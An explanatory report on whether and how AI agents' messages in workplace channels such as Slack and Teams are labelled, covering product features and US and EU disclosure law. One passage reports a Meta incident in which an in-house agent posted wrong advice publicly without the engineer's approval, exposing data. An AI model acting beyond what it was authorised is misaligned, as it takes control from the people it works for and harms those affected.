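# Labels on AI agents' posts in workplace channels: whether to require them and whether they work

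## What counts as an agent's post, and how do workplace tools mark it?

In workplace chat tools such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, colleagues post messages in channels that a whole team can read. Software has posted in channels for years, mostly fixed notices such as calendar reminders and alerts about failed builds. AI agents now post there too. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting messages or changing files, without a person directing each step. It writes ordinary sentences and can give advice or ask a colleague to do something, so its messages may look much like anyone else's. Companies and lawmakers therefore have to decide whether such messages should carry a label. Few researchers have tested how these labels affect readers in a real workplace channel.

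Suppose a software team plans to change the structure of its main database tonight, an operation engineers call a migration. A faulty migration can destroy data or take the product offline, and reversing one is often slow. That afternoon, a sentence appears in the team's release channel, where people agree on what goes live and when: "Tonight's database migration is safe to run." An agent wrote it. The engineer on duty has to decide how much weight to give it, and that depends partly on how it got into the channel, which could have happened in four ways.

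| How the sentence reached the channel | Name on the message | What readers can tell | What readers cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts it from its own account | The agent's | Software sent it | Whether anyone checked it |
| The agent posts it in a person's name | The person's | Whose name stands behind it | That an agent wrote and sent it, unless someone adds a mark |
| A person approves the agent's text before it goes out | The agent's or the person's | Only what the account name gives away | Whether anyone approved it, and how closely they read it |
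| A person pastes in an AI draft | The person's | Who sent it | Whether an AI wrote any of it, and how much the sender changed |

An agent's post is a message that an agent both wrote and sent, whether from its own account or a person's. An AI-drafted message is one that a person chose to send after an AI wrote some or all of the text, such as a pasted draft. Text that an agent wrote and a person approved has features of both, but it is best grouped with AI-drafted messages because a person decided to send it, even if the agent's account posts it.

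Labels differ in what they disclose. An identity label shows only that the author is an AI or that the text is AI-generated. A review-status label shows whether a person checked the post before it went out. An intent disclosure states what the system has been instructed to achieve, and for whom. In the release channel, it might state that the release manager set up the agent to keep launches on schedule. The engineer may well want to know that before trusting the agent's view of a risky change.

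Readers can make two kinds of mistake with AI output. Overreliance means acting on output that is wrong, as when an engineer runs a faulty migration because an agent vouched for it. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right, as when the engineer calls off a sound migration because the assurance came from a bot. A label that makes readers warier of everything an agent writes would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so a drop in trust doesn't by itself show that the label works.

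### Agents as members of the channel

On 23 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Tag, a product that adds Claude to a company's Slack channels. Anyone in a channel can give it a task by writing @Claude, and it replies in the thread. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), an internal version creates 65% of the code of the company's product team. That figure comes from the seller and describes one team of unusually committed users, so it is poor evidence of how far the practice has spread elsewhere. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes teams at the company that use it outside engineering, for data analysis and support tickets in shared channels. Slack's guide for developers is perhaps better evidence of general spread, because its examples include agents from Asana, Linear, Notion, GitHub and several other firms.

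Agents make some of these posts without being asked. At the launch, Fortune (2026) described an "ambient" setting in which the bot keeps employees informed and follows up on forgotten tasks unprompted. Anthropic says in its help pages that Claude replies to channel messages it judges to merit a reply, and that channel members can give it standing tasks that post on a schedule. This matters for labels because a colleague who tagged the agent knows where the answer came from, while someone who finds an unprompted post hours later has only the name on the message and any mark next to it to go by.

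### Posts from the agent's own account

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude uses its own accounts when it works in channels. Its Slack posts come from the Claude app, and the code changes it proposes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, appear under a Claude app there. The sample channel in Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* shows an "APP" badge beside Claude's name. A reader of the release channel can therefore tell that no human colleague typed the message.

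Slack's badge separates software from people, but it is not quite an identity label. Slack applies the same policies to apps with and without AI, and AI apps cannot interact with Slack differently from other apps. A script that checks whether last night's backup finished is an app too. A reader who wants to know whether a message about a migration came from a language model or a fixed test has to work it out from the app's name and style.

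Slack has a narrower mark for agents. According to Slack's *Developing an agent*, a permission called assistant:write gets an app "labeled as an agent in the Slack UI", but the developer has to request it. The guide does not specify where the label appears, so whether it appears beside each message in a channel is unverified. It is also unclear whether an app that sends a language model's text without the permission would get any mark beyond the general badge.

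The meaning of an account name can also change. Slack long used the Slackbot account to send routine notices, such as when someone joined a channel. Slackbot later became Slack's AI assistant, so one name covered both fixed system text and AI conversation. In June 2026 Slack (2026) moved the notices, including old ones, to a separate account named "Slack", giving clarity as the reason.

### What Slack advises and what its software enforces

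Most of what Slack offers on labelling is advice. *Agent design*, its guide for developers, starts from the principle that users should never have to wonder whether they are dealing with a person or an automated system. An agent's name should therefore describe its function, as "Deal Desk" does, because a human first name can make this unclear. Its avatar should be clearly non-human, and its profile should state what it does. By these standards, the agent in the release channel would be called "Migration Check" and have a picture of a database, rather than "Sam" with a smiling face. Developers do not always follow this advice, and Slack seems to accept this. The same guide uses Claude, which has a human first name, as an example of how to write a good summary of a finished task.

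The guide has additional recommendations for agents that act on a user's behalf. Developers should label such actions "on behalf of [user]", so that recipients know that a human authorized the action and an agent performed it. If the agent creates content that the user has not reviewed, the developer should add a visible indicator that the content is AI-generated and unreviewed. This is a full review-status label. Slack's example shows the notice at the top of a canvas, a document inside Slack. The guide has no example of one on a short channel message.

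Slack asks developers to mark content only when nobody has reviewed it, but the mark is optional. A missing mark may therefore mean either that a person checked the post or that the developer never built the mark, and readers might assume the first.

Slack advises developers to add a footer to an app's messages stating that a large language model generated the response. Its sample text ends with "Review carefully before acting on the response; it may contain bias or hallucinations." (Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.) The developer adds the disclaimer in a separate block under the message and can choose the wording, so two agents in the same channel may carry different disclaimers, or one may carry none.

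The software itself enforces much less. It controls an app's permissions and records which app sent a message. Slack's staff also review apps before listing them in its public marketplace, though it is unverified whether they reject an app for lacking a disclaimer. The naming rules, the "on behalf of" wording, the notice on unreviewed content and the footer all depend on the person who builds the agent.

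### Posts in a person's name

Slack allows an app to post under a person's name in two ways. The first changes only how the message looks. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, the reference page for the command that sends messages, an app with an extra permission can post messages that seem to come from a user in the conversation, with that user's name and profile photo. Slack's *chat:write.customize scope* describes this permission as sending messages "as your Slack app with a customized username and avatar". The app may post this way only with the user's consent, and should do so only in response to something the user did, after ample warning. The permission is a technical requirement, while the other conditions are rules of conduct for the developer.

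A message posted under a borrowed name still belongs to the app. A maintainer of Slack's programming tools told a developer on GitHub in 2024 that the name and icon change but "the message is still by a bot user". The stored record in Slack's own example also keeps an identifier for the bot. Slack's reference page does not make clear whether the "APP" badge stays visible next to the borrowed name, so that point is unverified. It matters a great deal, because without the badge the engineer would see the database lead's name and no hint that software was involved.

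An app that sends a message while impersonating another user also cannot delete it with Slack's ordinary delete command. If the agent vouched for the migration in the database lead's name and then found a fault, it could not use that command to withdraw the message.

The second route uses the person's own credentials. Slack runs a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI programs to other software. Through it, outside programs such as Claude, Cursor and Perplexity can read channels and draft, schedule and send messages, using a token (a digital key) that the user has granted. Administrators decide which programs to approve, and audit logs give them a record of what the programs do. Slack's overview of the server doesn't describe any mark that other people in the channel would see, so a colleague reading a message may be unable to tell that an AI program sent it.

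Individual tools sometimes fill the gap. One small tool, listed in Glama's *send_message*, adds a robot-face emoji when it posts with a person's token, so that recipients know an AI assisted. When it posts as an app, its makers rely on the app's identity to show this. Other tools don't have to do either. Redpanda, a company that sells infrastructure for agents, lets them post through a shared bot account or through each user's own Slack identity, according to its *Slack Managed MCP Server*. The same agent could post the same sentence about the migration under either name, depending on how someone configured it.

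Marks of this kind can also be removed. The automation service Pipedream adds the line "Sent via Pipedream Connect" to Slack messages, and a customer asked on the company's forum which subscription would remove it. The reply suggested switching off a setting.

### Approved text and pasted drafts

Claude Tag has an approval step for requests that need a tool from the user's own Claude account, such as a calendar or an email inbox. Claude first asks for permission in a prompt that only that user can see. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, if the user chooses "Allow", Claude holds back results that look sensitive and posts the rest directly. If the user chooses "Allow with review", the user approves every result before it reaches the channel. Owners of enterprise accounts can require review or remove the option to review everything. Only a limited number of organizations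 have the feature so far.

After someone approves a result, Claude posts it in the thread. Anthropic documents no mark that distinguishes approved results from those posted directly, and only the person who made the request can open the session with the detailed work. If the documentation is complete on this point, the engineer on duty could not tell whether the database lead had read the message about the migration. Even with a mark, colleagues would not know how carefully someone had checked the result, since approving can mean anything from repeating the test to clicking a button. Slack warns developers in its design guide that asking users to confirm every action trains them to click through without reading.

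Something close to the migration example happened at Meta in March 2026. The Information first reported the incident, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added the company's account. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, expecting a private answer, but the agent posted its reply to the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as a SEV1, its second-highest severity level, but said that no user data was mishandled.

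According to Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, the employee knew that the reply came from a bot, because a disclaimer in the footer indicated it and the employee's own answer in the thread confirmed it. So an identity label that the reader had noticed did not prevent overreliance. This is a single case, and the account of what the employee knew comes from a company with an interest in blaming the employee's judgment. Neither report gives the wording of the footer, so it is unclear whether readers could have learned from it that nobody had approved the answer, which was arguably the most important thing for them to know.

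When someone copies text from a chatbot and posts it in Slack or Teams, it appears as an ordinary message from that person. Slack's and Microsoft's labelling guidance is for app developers and does not cover this case. Readers may suspect from the style that a chatbot wrote the text, but only the sender can disclose where it came from.

### The AI label in Microsoft Teams

Microsoft supplies a ready-made label for Teams, whereas Slack mostly leaves developers to write their own. Microsoft's *Best Practices*, part of its current documentation for Teams developers, recommends an indicator on AI-generated messages, which developers add with one short instruction in the code that sends the message. An older Microsoft page, *Bot messages with AI-generated content*, explains that the developer tags the message with the value "AIGeneratedContent". Teams then displays the words "AI generated" next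 to the bot's name, and a reader who moves the cursor over them sees a warning that AI-generated content may be incorrect. Developers cannot change either text. This keeps the labels uniform, but it also prevents developers from adding anything more specific to them, for instance that the database lead has read the post.

Microsoft offers developers a set of ready-made components called the Teams AI library. Bots built with it label their AI-written messages by default, because the library's standard command for sending those messages attaches the label. Developers can rewrite that command to control whether the label appears. For bots built by other means, the label is only a recommendation. Microsoft describes no check by which Teams itself would recognize AI text and label it.

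According to the older page, as of July 2024 the label worked in one-to-one and group chats but not in channels, and only in the web and desktop versions of Teams. Three points remain unverified: whether Microsoft has since extended the label to channels and phones, what badge, if any, Teams puts on app accounts, and whether an app can post under a person's name in Teams.

In customer service, by contrast, the business that deploys the agent can decide whether outsiders see a label. Intercom sells an agent called Fin that answers customers' questions. Fin's messages used to carry an "AI Agent" label automatically. According to Intercom's *AI Agent Disclosure*, client companies can now switch the label off in the chat window, and it is off by default for those that started using Fin there after 10 July 2025. Intercom also provides an introductory message that names Fin as an AI agent, but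 clients can edit it. Intercom makes its clients responsible for telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and notes that some regions may require this by law. The next section covers how far such duties apply between colleagues.

### Where a mark can get lost

A mark shown in the channel may not appear elsewhere, and notifications are the clearest case. Developers can build a Slack message from blocks, such as a paragraph, a button or a line of small print, and supply a plain-text version that Slack uses for the notification. The disclaimer that Slack recommends is a block, so an engineer who glances at a phone may read that tonight's migration is safe to run and see no disclaimer, unless the developer repeated it in the plain text.

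Screen readers, which read a screen aloud to blind users, have the same problem inside the channel. By default they read the plain text and skip the blocks. Slack tells developers either to put all necessary content in the plain text or to leave that field empty, in which case Slack tries to assemble a version from the blocks it supports. If a developer does neither, screen readers will by default skip a label that appears only in the blocks, so only sighted colleagues will see it.

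The layout of both products suggests that copied text loses its label, though this is unverified. The badge is next to the author's name and the footer is below the message, so a person who copies only the sentence would leave both behind. If that person then pastes it into another channel, the claim about the migration would appear under a colleague's name, and readers there would see no label showing that AI wrote it, as with any pasted AI draft.

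Slack's record of a message sent by an app contains the bot's identifier, so search results and exported files could show it. It is unverified whether Slack or Teams marks app messages in either place in a way that an ordinary reader would notice.

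## Do disclosure laws reach messages between colleagues?

Slack and Microsoft leave most labels on agents' posts to the people who build the agents, so a label is compulsory only where a law requires it. The American bot and chatbot laws discussed here don't require one between colleagues, because they protect consumers, voters and users of companion chatbots. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that interact with people in any setting, including work, and an employer that builds its own agent can be the one required to disclose it. The article makes an exception where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. That exception probably lets many internal agents post without a label, but it is much harder to rely on when an agent posts in a person's name.

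### California's bot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019. It forbids people and organizations from using a bot online to deceive someone in California, but only when several conditions are all met.

The account must be a bot, which the statute defines as an automated online account on which people produce none, or almost none, of the actions and posts. The definition applies to the account as a whole, so a single automated message does not make an account a bot. An agent's own Slack account would fit this part of the definition. So would the account of a simple script that reports failed backups, because the definition does not mention AI. An agent that occasionally posts through the database lead's own account would probably not make that account a bot, since the lead writes most of what appears there. If the agent's app only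 borrows the lead's name and photo, the message still belongs to the app's account, which could be a bot.

The communication must also be online, which the law defines as appearing on a "public-facing Internet Web site, Web application, or digital application", including social networks and publications. On the natural reading, "public-facing" describes all three items, so a staff-only release channel in a company's private Slack workspace falls outside the law. A Slack community that anyone can join might be public-facing. The alternative reading, that "public-facing" describes only the website and any digital application counts, is weak because it would make the word almost pointless. A business could change whether the law covers its messages by moving them from a site to an app. Whether a court has ruled on the question is unverified.

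California's ban on deceptive bots, SB 1001, has no minimum audience size, so a bot that deceives customers on a small shop's website can break the law. An unsigned legal guide, *California Bot Disclosure Law (SB 1001)*, incorrectly says that disclosure is required only on platforms with at least ten million monthly US users. That figure comes from the statute's definition of "online platform", a site or application with that many US visitors or users in most of the previous twelve months. The ban does not use the term, which appears only in a later clause exempting service providers of online platforms, such as web hosts and internet service providers. The law firm Perkins Coie also connects the figure to that exemption.

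The definition is probably left over from an earlier draft. The March 2018 version would have required online platforms to let users report violations, respond to those reports quickly and regularly inform the state's Attorney General about them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018). The legislature dropped these duties before passing the bill. The California Legislature's more recent *CA AB410* would apparently have removed the definition too, but a committee held the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

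Even on a public site, hiding that an account is a bot breaks the law only if the user intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. The purpose must also be to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election. An agent that wrongly tells an engineer that a migration is safe doesn't meet these conditions, because although its owner may have been careless, nobody is deceiving the engineer to make a sale.

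Under SB 1001, a bot's user avoids liability by disclosing that it is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot communicates with. The user does not have to say what technology the bot runs on, who controls it or whether anyone checked its messages. The statute is closer to a ban on a certain kind of fraud, with disclosure as a defence, than to a general duty to label automated messages.

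SB 1001, California's bot law, does not specify an enforcer or a penalty. The Attorney General could probably still act against a company that broke it under the state's general unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful business practices.

### Other American laws

New Jersey's *P.L.2019, c.486* requires anyone who uses an online bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate, or to seek support in an election, to disclose the bot at the outset, even if they don't intend to deceive. For these uses it is stricter than SB 1001, since a company cannot defend a hidden sales bot by showing that everything it told customers was true. But it comes no closer to covering a release channel, because *New Jersey § 56:18-1* also defines "online" as public-facing. Before the bill passed, the New Jersey Assembly Democrats listed civil penalties of $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second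 and $10,000 for each one after that.

Under the Utah Legislature's *13-77-103 Required disclosures* (2025), a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction generally must disclose it only if the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks. People in regulated occupations have a stricter duty to disclose generative AI prominently to those receiving their services, at the start of a spoken interaction or before a written one begins. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), this duty applies only to high-risk interactions.

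The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) protects suppliers from enforcement if their AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout the interaction. Otherwise, the state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine them up to $2,500 per violation, according to Orrick's *Utah enacts AI disclosure law for consumer transactions* (2025). A duty to disclose only when asked would be a poor model for workplace channels, because readers have to suspect that an AI wrote a message before they ask, and a post under a colleague's name gives them little reason to.

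A 2025 Maine law forbids businesses to use a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. Breaking it also violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which the Attorney General enforces. Unlike Utah's rule, Maine's applies even if the consumer doesn't ask. A colleague reading a work message is not a consumer under either rule.

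California's SB 243, also passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours. The law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance, so it doesn't cover an ordinary workplace agent.

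| Law | Who must disclose | When | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot for the kinds of deception it forbids | No fixed time, but the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous | Not named; probably the Attorney General through unfair competition law |
| New Jersey's bot law | Anyone using an online bot for sales, advertising or election appeals | At the outset | Unverified |
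| Utah's AI disclosure law | Suppliers dealing with consumers, and people in regulated occupations | When a consumer clearly asks; at or before the start for high-risk regulated services | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Maine's chatbot law | Businesses whose chatbots could mislead consumers | No fixed time, but the notice must be clear and conspicuous | Attorney General |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | When users could mistake the chatbot for a human, with repeated reminders for known minors | People injured by a violation, through a lawsuit |

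It is unverified whether anyone has successfully enforced these disclosure rules or how many firms comply with them. Their penalties are therefore weak evidence of how often consumers see a disclosure, or of what a similar rule would achieve at work.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance on the article two weeks earlier. Its website presents the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) as adopted, and the full text is in the Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce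 the rules, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers must disclose that AI made certain published texts and deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. They must also notify people of systems that infer emotions or categorize people from biometric data. The provider therefore has the duty most relevant to a workplace channel, which is to inform readers that they are dealing with an AI.

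### When an employer becomes a provider

An employer can be a provider even if it never sells an AI product. The European Commission gives the example of a company that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service in the EU for its own use, under its own name or trademark. If the software team builds its own "Migration Check" agent, the company is responsible for designing the disclosure. Hiring a contractor to build the agent would not necessarily change this, because the definition of a provider includes companies that have others develop their systems.

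Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that the duty also covers companies that build applications on another firm's language model, because Article 50 applies to AI systems rather than models. A model is the trained component that produces the text. The system also includes the software that reads the channel, determines when to post and sends the message.

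By contrast, an employer that adds a finished product to Slack without modifying it or adding components is normally a deployer, and the vendor remains the provider. An employer that retrains an existing system on new data and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the modified system. Many cases will fall between these two. For example, a company might give a purchased agent a new name, custom instructions and access to its databases without changing the model. The guidelines do not specify how much configuration makes that company a provider, so it would be unwise to assume that the vendor alone is responsible for disclosure.

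Under the guidelines, a person who uses the agent at work is not normally a separate deployer, because employees who act under a company's instructions and control don't count as deployers distinct from the company. So the database lead whose name appears on an agent's post would not become responsible under the Act merely by using the company's agent as instructed.

Companies outside the EU can also fall under Article 50. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the general scope rule, which covers providers that put systems into service in the EU, wherever they are located. Under the guidelines, the Act also applies when the output of a foreign provider's system is used in the EU, though incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorized use should not be enough on its own. An American company that runs a shared release channel for teams in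 California and Dublin would have difficulty arguing that the Dublin team's use was unforeseeable.

### The duty to inform people

Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission, this should help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and adjust their trust to the system. Experiments can test whether a notice does these things, and the next section describes one on an Article 50 label.

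The duty applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with people. It does not cover simple automatic replies that follow fixed rules, so a script that reports a failed backup needs no notice, even though California's definition of a bot could include the script. An interaction requires the capacity for a two-way exchange, but a person does not have to start it, and a single message and reply can be enough. An agent therefore interacts with a channel's members if it posts about an upcoming migration without being asked and can answer questions in the thread.

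It is less clear whether the law covers an agent that posts a nightly summary but cannot receive replies. The guidelines include AI content that elicits a human response, which might cover a post that leads an engineer to start a migration. But they also require that people can provide input to the system, which this agent doesn't allow. A provider could reasonably argue that the agent only publishes information and doesn't interact with anyone. If so, the law would treat two identical messages differently because only one agent can answer questions about its message, even though readers of the other agent's message may have fewer ways to discover a mistake.

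Direct interaction also requires the AI system itself to deliver its output. If a customer service worker uses an AI tool to help write an answer, the customer is not interacting directly with the AI. The same reasoning covers a database lead who asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and pastes it into the release channel. Under the guidelines, though, the mere possibility of human intervention does not remove the duty to disclose. If a service mixes AI and human responses, it must disclose the AI ones unless people have properly reviewed and sent them as the main participants in the conversation.

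This leaves some doubt about messages that a person approves but the agent posts from its own account, as Claude Tag can do. The agent may also answer the replies. If the person approved the message without reading it, the company would struggle to call that proper review. A careful check by the database lead would strengthen the case for an exemption, but the guidelines' wording also implies that the person sends the message.

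Under the guidelines, agents have an additional duty to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will encounter people, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever an encounter is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to the people instructing it at important steps, such as when it requests authorization or reports results.

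The requirement to name the person behind an agent provides only part of an intent disclosure, because the agent's instructions can stay hidden. A provider might challenge this requirement in court, since the Commission's summary of Article 50(1) mentions only informing people that they are interacting with an AI. For now, Slack's advice to label an action "on behalf of [user]" fits the guidelines well if the post also makes clear that an AI performed it.

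### When the AI is obvious

Providers do not have to tell people they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious, in the circumstances, to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect member of the audience. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where "there is almost no doubt left". It also warns that knowing AI agents exist is different from recognizing one in a particular conversation.

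The exception is still likely to be most useful at work. The guidelines give two examples: an internal assistant, for instance in human resources, legal work or IT support, for properly trained staff who are AI literate and know they are using AI, and an assistant for writing or reviewing code that is available only to professional developers. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also treats internal assistants as generally needing no additional notice when trained staff clearly understand what they are using.

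These examples support an exception for many internal agents, but they describe tools that employees open themselves. When an agent posts in a channel unprompted, the exception depends largely on its name, avatar and usual role there. An agent called "Migration Check" whose profile identifies it as AI could meet the test for a trained team, but one called "Sam" with a human face probably could not, even if Slack shows a small "APP" badge next to the name.

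The audience can also change, since contractors and new employees may join the channel without learning that one of its regular contributors is an agent. Under the guidelines, providers should consider everyone who could reasonably be in the audience, so training the original team would not be enough. Another section has an example from outside the workplace, in which the exception does not cover helpdesk chatbots whose answers users may think came from a human.

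The Act's separate rule on AI literacy does not guarantee the necessary training. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened that rule, so employers must now take measures to support the development of staff literacy rather than ensure it. A company could offer general AI training and still have engineers who do not recognize its migration agent. To rely on the exception, it needs grounds for thinking that those engineers understand the agent's posts.

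If the exception applies, it appears to remove the whole duty in Article 50(1), including the guidelines' requirement to name the person the agent acts for. This is a weakness in workplaces, where it may be obvious that "Migration Check" is an AI but unclear whether it acts for the database lead, who wants a safe migration, or the release manager, who wants to launch tonight.

### What counts as a notice

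According to the European Commission, providers can choose how to inform people under Article 50, as long as the information is clear and distinguishable and people receive it by the time of the first interaction. One of its examples is an AI label at the top of an email that an agent wrote. A similar label at the top of a Slack message would be reasonable, as would Microsoft's "AI generated" label in Teams, where it is available.

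Under the guidelines, some methods are not enough on their own, including statements hidden in terms and conditions, machine-readable marks that people cannot see, vague references to an "assistant" and general notices that a website uses AI. The guidelines also reject statements that mention only the underlying technology, such as "this system uses LLMs". Slack's suggested footer is better because it tells readers that a large language model generated the response, but many of them would understand "AI-generated" more easily. Slack's "APP" badge is too ambiguous to serve as the whole notice, since fixed scripts carry it too.

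One prominent notice before a person's first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. Riskier settings may need reminders, and the guidelines include among these situations where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. A release channel where agents can influence database changes could be one. The guidelines also warn of habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal they see repeatedly, and advise providers to match the number of notices to the context.

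Each new person's first interaction counts separately, so an announcement when the company introduces the agent does not cover an engineer who joins the channel three months later. Labelling every post is the simplest way to reach new members, though regular members may stop noticing the label. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI if someone asks what it is. Utah has a similar rule, but here the duty applies in addition to the initial notice.

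Providers also have to consider applicable accessibility requirements. Article 50 does not create new ones, but where they apply, a label that screen readers skip may not meet them.

### Machine-readable marks

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to put marks that software can detect in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Providers must also make available a way to detect the marks. A watermark hidden in an agent's text might help a company trace where the text came from, but an engineer reading the release channel wouldn't see it, so it cannot replace the notice that Article 50(1) requires.

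The European Commission excludes source code, very short outputs such as single words, and machine-to-machine communication that people do not see from the marking duty. Providers also do not need to mark grammar corrections and other minor edits that leave the meaning unchanged. An AI-generated summary is new text, so it needs a mark unless another exception applies.

Some internal technical output needs no mark either. Three conditions must all hold:

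- The output is strictly technical, such as technical instructions or internal documentation.
- Only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organization is meant to see it.
- The output is not meant for people outside the company, and safeguards prevent foreseeable misuse.

An agent's statement that a database migration is safe could qualify for this exception if only the relevant staff can access the release channel. The company would have a weaker case if the agent also wrote general staff announcements or posted in channels shared with clients. The exception removes only the marking duty, so the company would still have to decide whether readers need a visible notice that the author is an AI.

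The European Union's Digital Omnibus gave providers of generative systems "placed on the market before 2 August 2026" until 2 December 2026 to start adding these marks. Systems placed on the market on or after 2 August had no transition period. The extension did not affect the duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI, which applied to both new and old systems from 2 August.

In-house agents are a harder case because the guidelines describe the extension as covering systems "placed on the market or put into service" before that date, while the regulation covers only those placed on the market. An employer that builds an agent only for its own staff puts it into service but does not place it on the market. The regulation should prevail because the guidelines are not binding. Its drafters also used both phrases in a neighbouring rule on high-risk systems, which suggests that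 they left in-house systems out of this extension deliberately. On that reading, an existing in-house agent needed marks from 2 August unless another exception applied. An employer that waited until December can point to the guidelines, but it has less support in the law. Both dates have now passed, so all systems covered by the duty should have the marks.

### Text for the public and the code of practice

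Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The requirement does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule can cover a company report for investors or an article about a town council's decision. It does not cover posts in an ordinary release channel, because the European Commission does not regard texts on internal corporate networks as published.

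The rule does usefully define human review. A person with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, including whether its facts are accurate. Checking the spelling or quickly approving the text is not enough, and the exemption no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the review. A company could use the same standard for a review-status label, so that "reviewed" on a migration post means an engineer checked the claim. Article 50 doesn't require companies to use that standard, or any review-status label, for internal messages.

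The EU also has a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026. Companies can choose to sign it to help show that they meet the rules on machine-readable marks and on labels for deepfakes and public-interest text. According to the European Union, signing a code of this type does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the law. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission expects them, for example, to compare those methods with the code's.

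The code does not cover the duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* says that providers can choose adequate measures for that duty, taking the guidelines into account. An employer therefore cannot deal with notices in its release channel just by signing the code.

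National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. It would therefore probably supervise Anthropic as the provider of Claude Tag, while a national authority would supervise an employer that built its own agent on Anthropic's model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including an employee who reads the agent's posts, can complain to the authorities.

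Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The law has applied for only four months. It is unverified whether any authority has fined a company under Article 50, or whether anyone has measured how many workplace agents comply with it.

### The migration post under each law

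Suppose the release channel has members in California, New Jersey, Utah, Maine and Ireland, and the agent posts the sentence about the migration from its own account. SB 1001 doesn't require a label because the channel is private and nobody is trying to influence a sale or a vote. New Jersey's law doesn't require one either, because it is limited to public-facing services and to sales, advertising and elections. The Utah and Maine laws don't apply because the engineer is not dealing with the company as a consumer. SB 243 doesn't apply because the agent is not a companion chatbot.

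In Ireland, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act may apply. If the company built the agent, it is the provider and must inform the engineer that the agent is an AI, unless this is obvious. The company would have a good case that it is obvious if the agent has a clear name and a suitable profile and the team has been trained to work with it. Otherwise, the post should identify its author as an AI and name the person the agent acts for. The company may not need a machine-readable mark if the agent's output is strictly technical and stays within a restricted group. The public-interest rule does not apply.

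The American laws would still not require a label if the agent posted the same sentence in the database lead's name. The false name might help show an intent to mislead about identity under SB 1001, but the other conditions would still be missing. In Utah, asking whether the lead really wrote the message would not create a duty to answer, because there is no consumer transaction.

The result under Article 50(1) is likely to change if the agent posts under the lead's name and photo. These give the engineer a strong reason to think a person wrote the post, so the provider can hardly call the AI's involvement obvious. If the lead did not review and send the post, the agent should disclose that it is an AI acting on the lead's behalf. A robot-face emoji, which one Slack tool adds to such messages, may be too ambiguous by itself. "AI agent, on behalf of [lead's name]" would be clearer. The conditions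 for machine-readable marking are the same as for a post from the agent's own account.

Responsibility for the notice depends on who built the agent. If the company built it, the company must design the notice. If the lead connected an outside vendor's product to Slack, the vendor is normally the provider responsible for the notice, even though the message carries the lead's name. Slack is not responsible under Article 50 merely because it transmits the message, although the Commission encourages such services to preserve labels and marks. If the lead had instead read and checked an AI draft, then pasted it into the channel, Article 50(1) would not require a notice.

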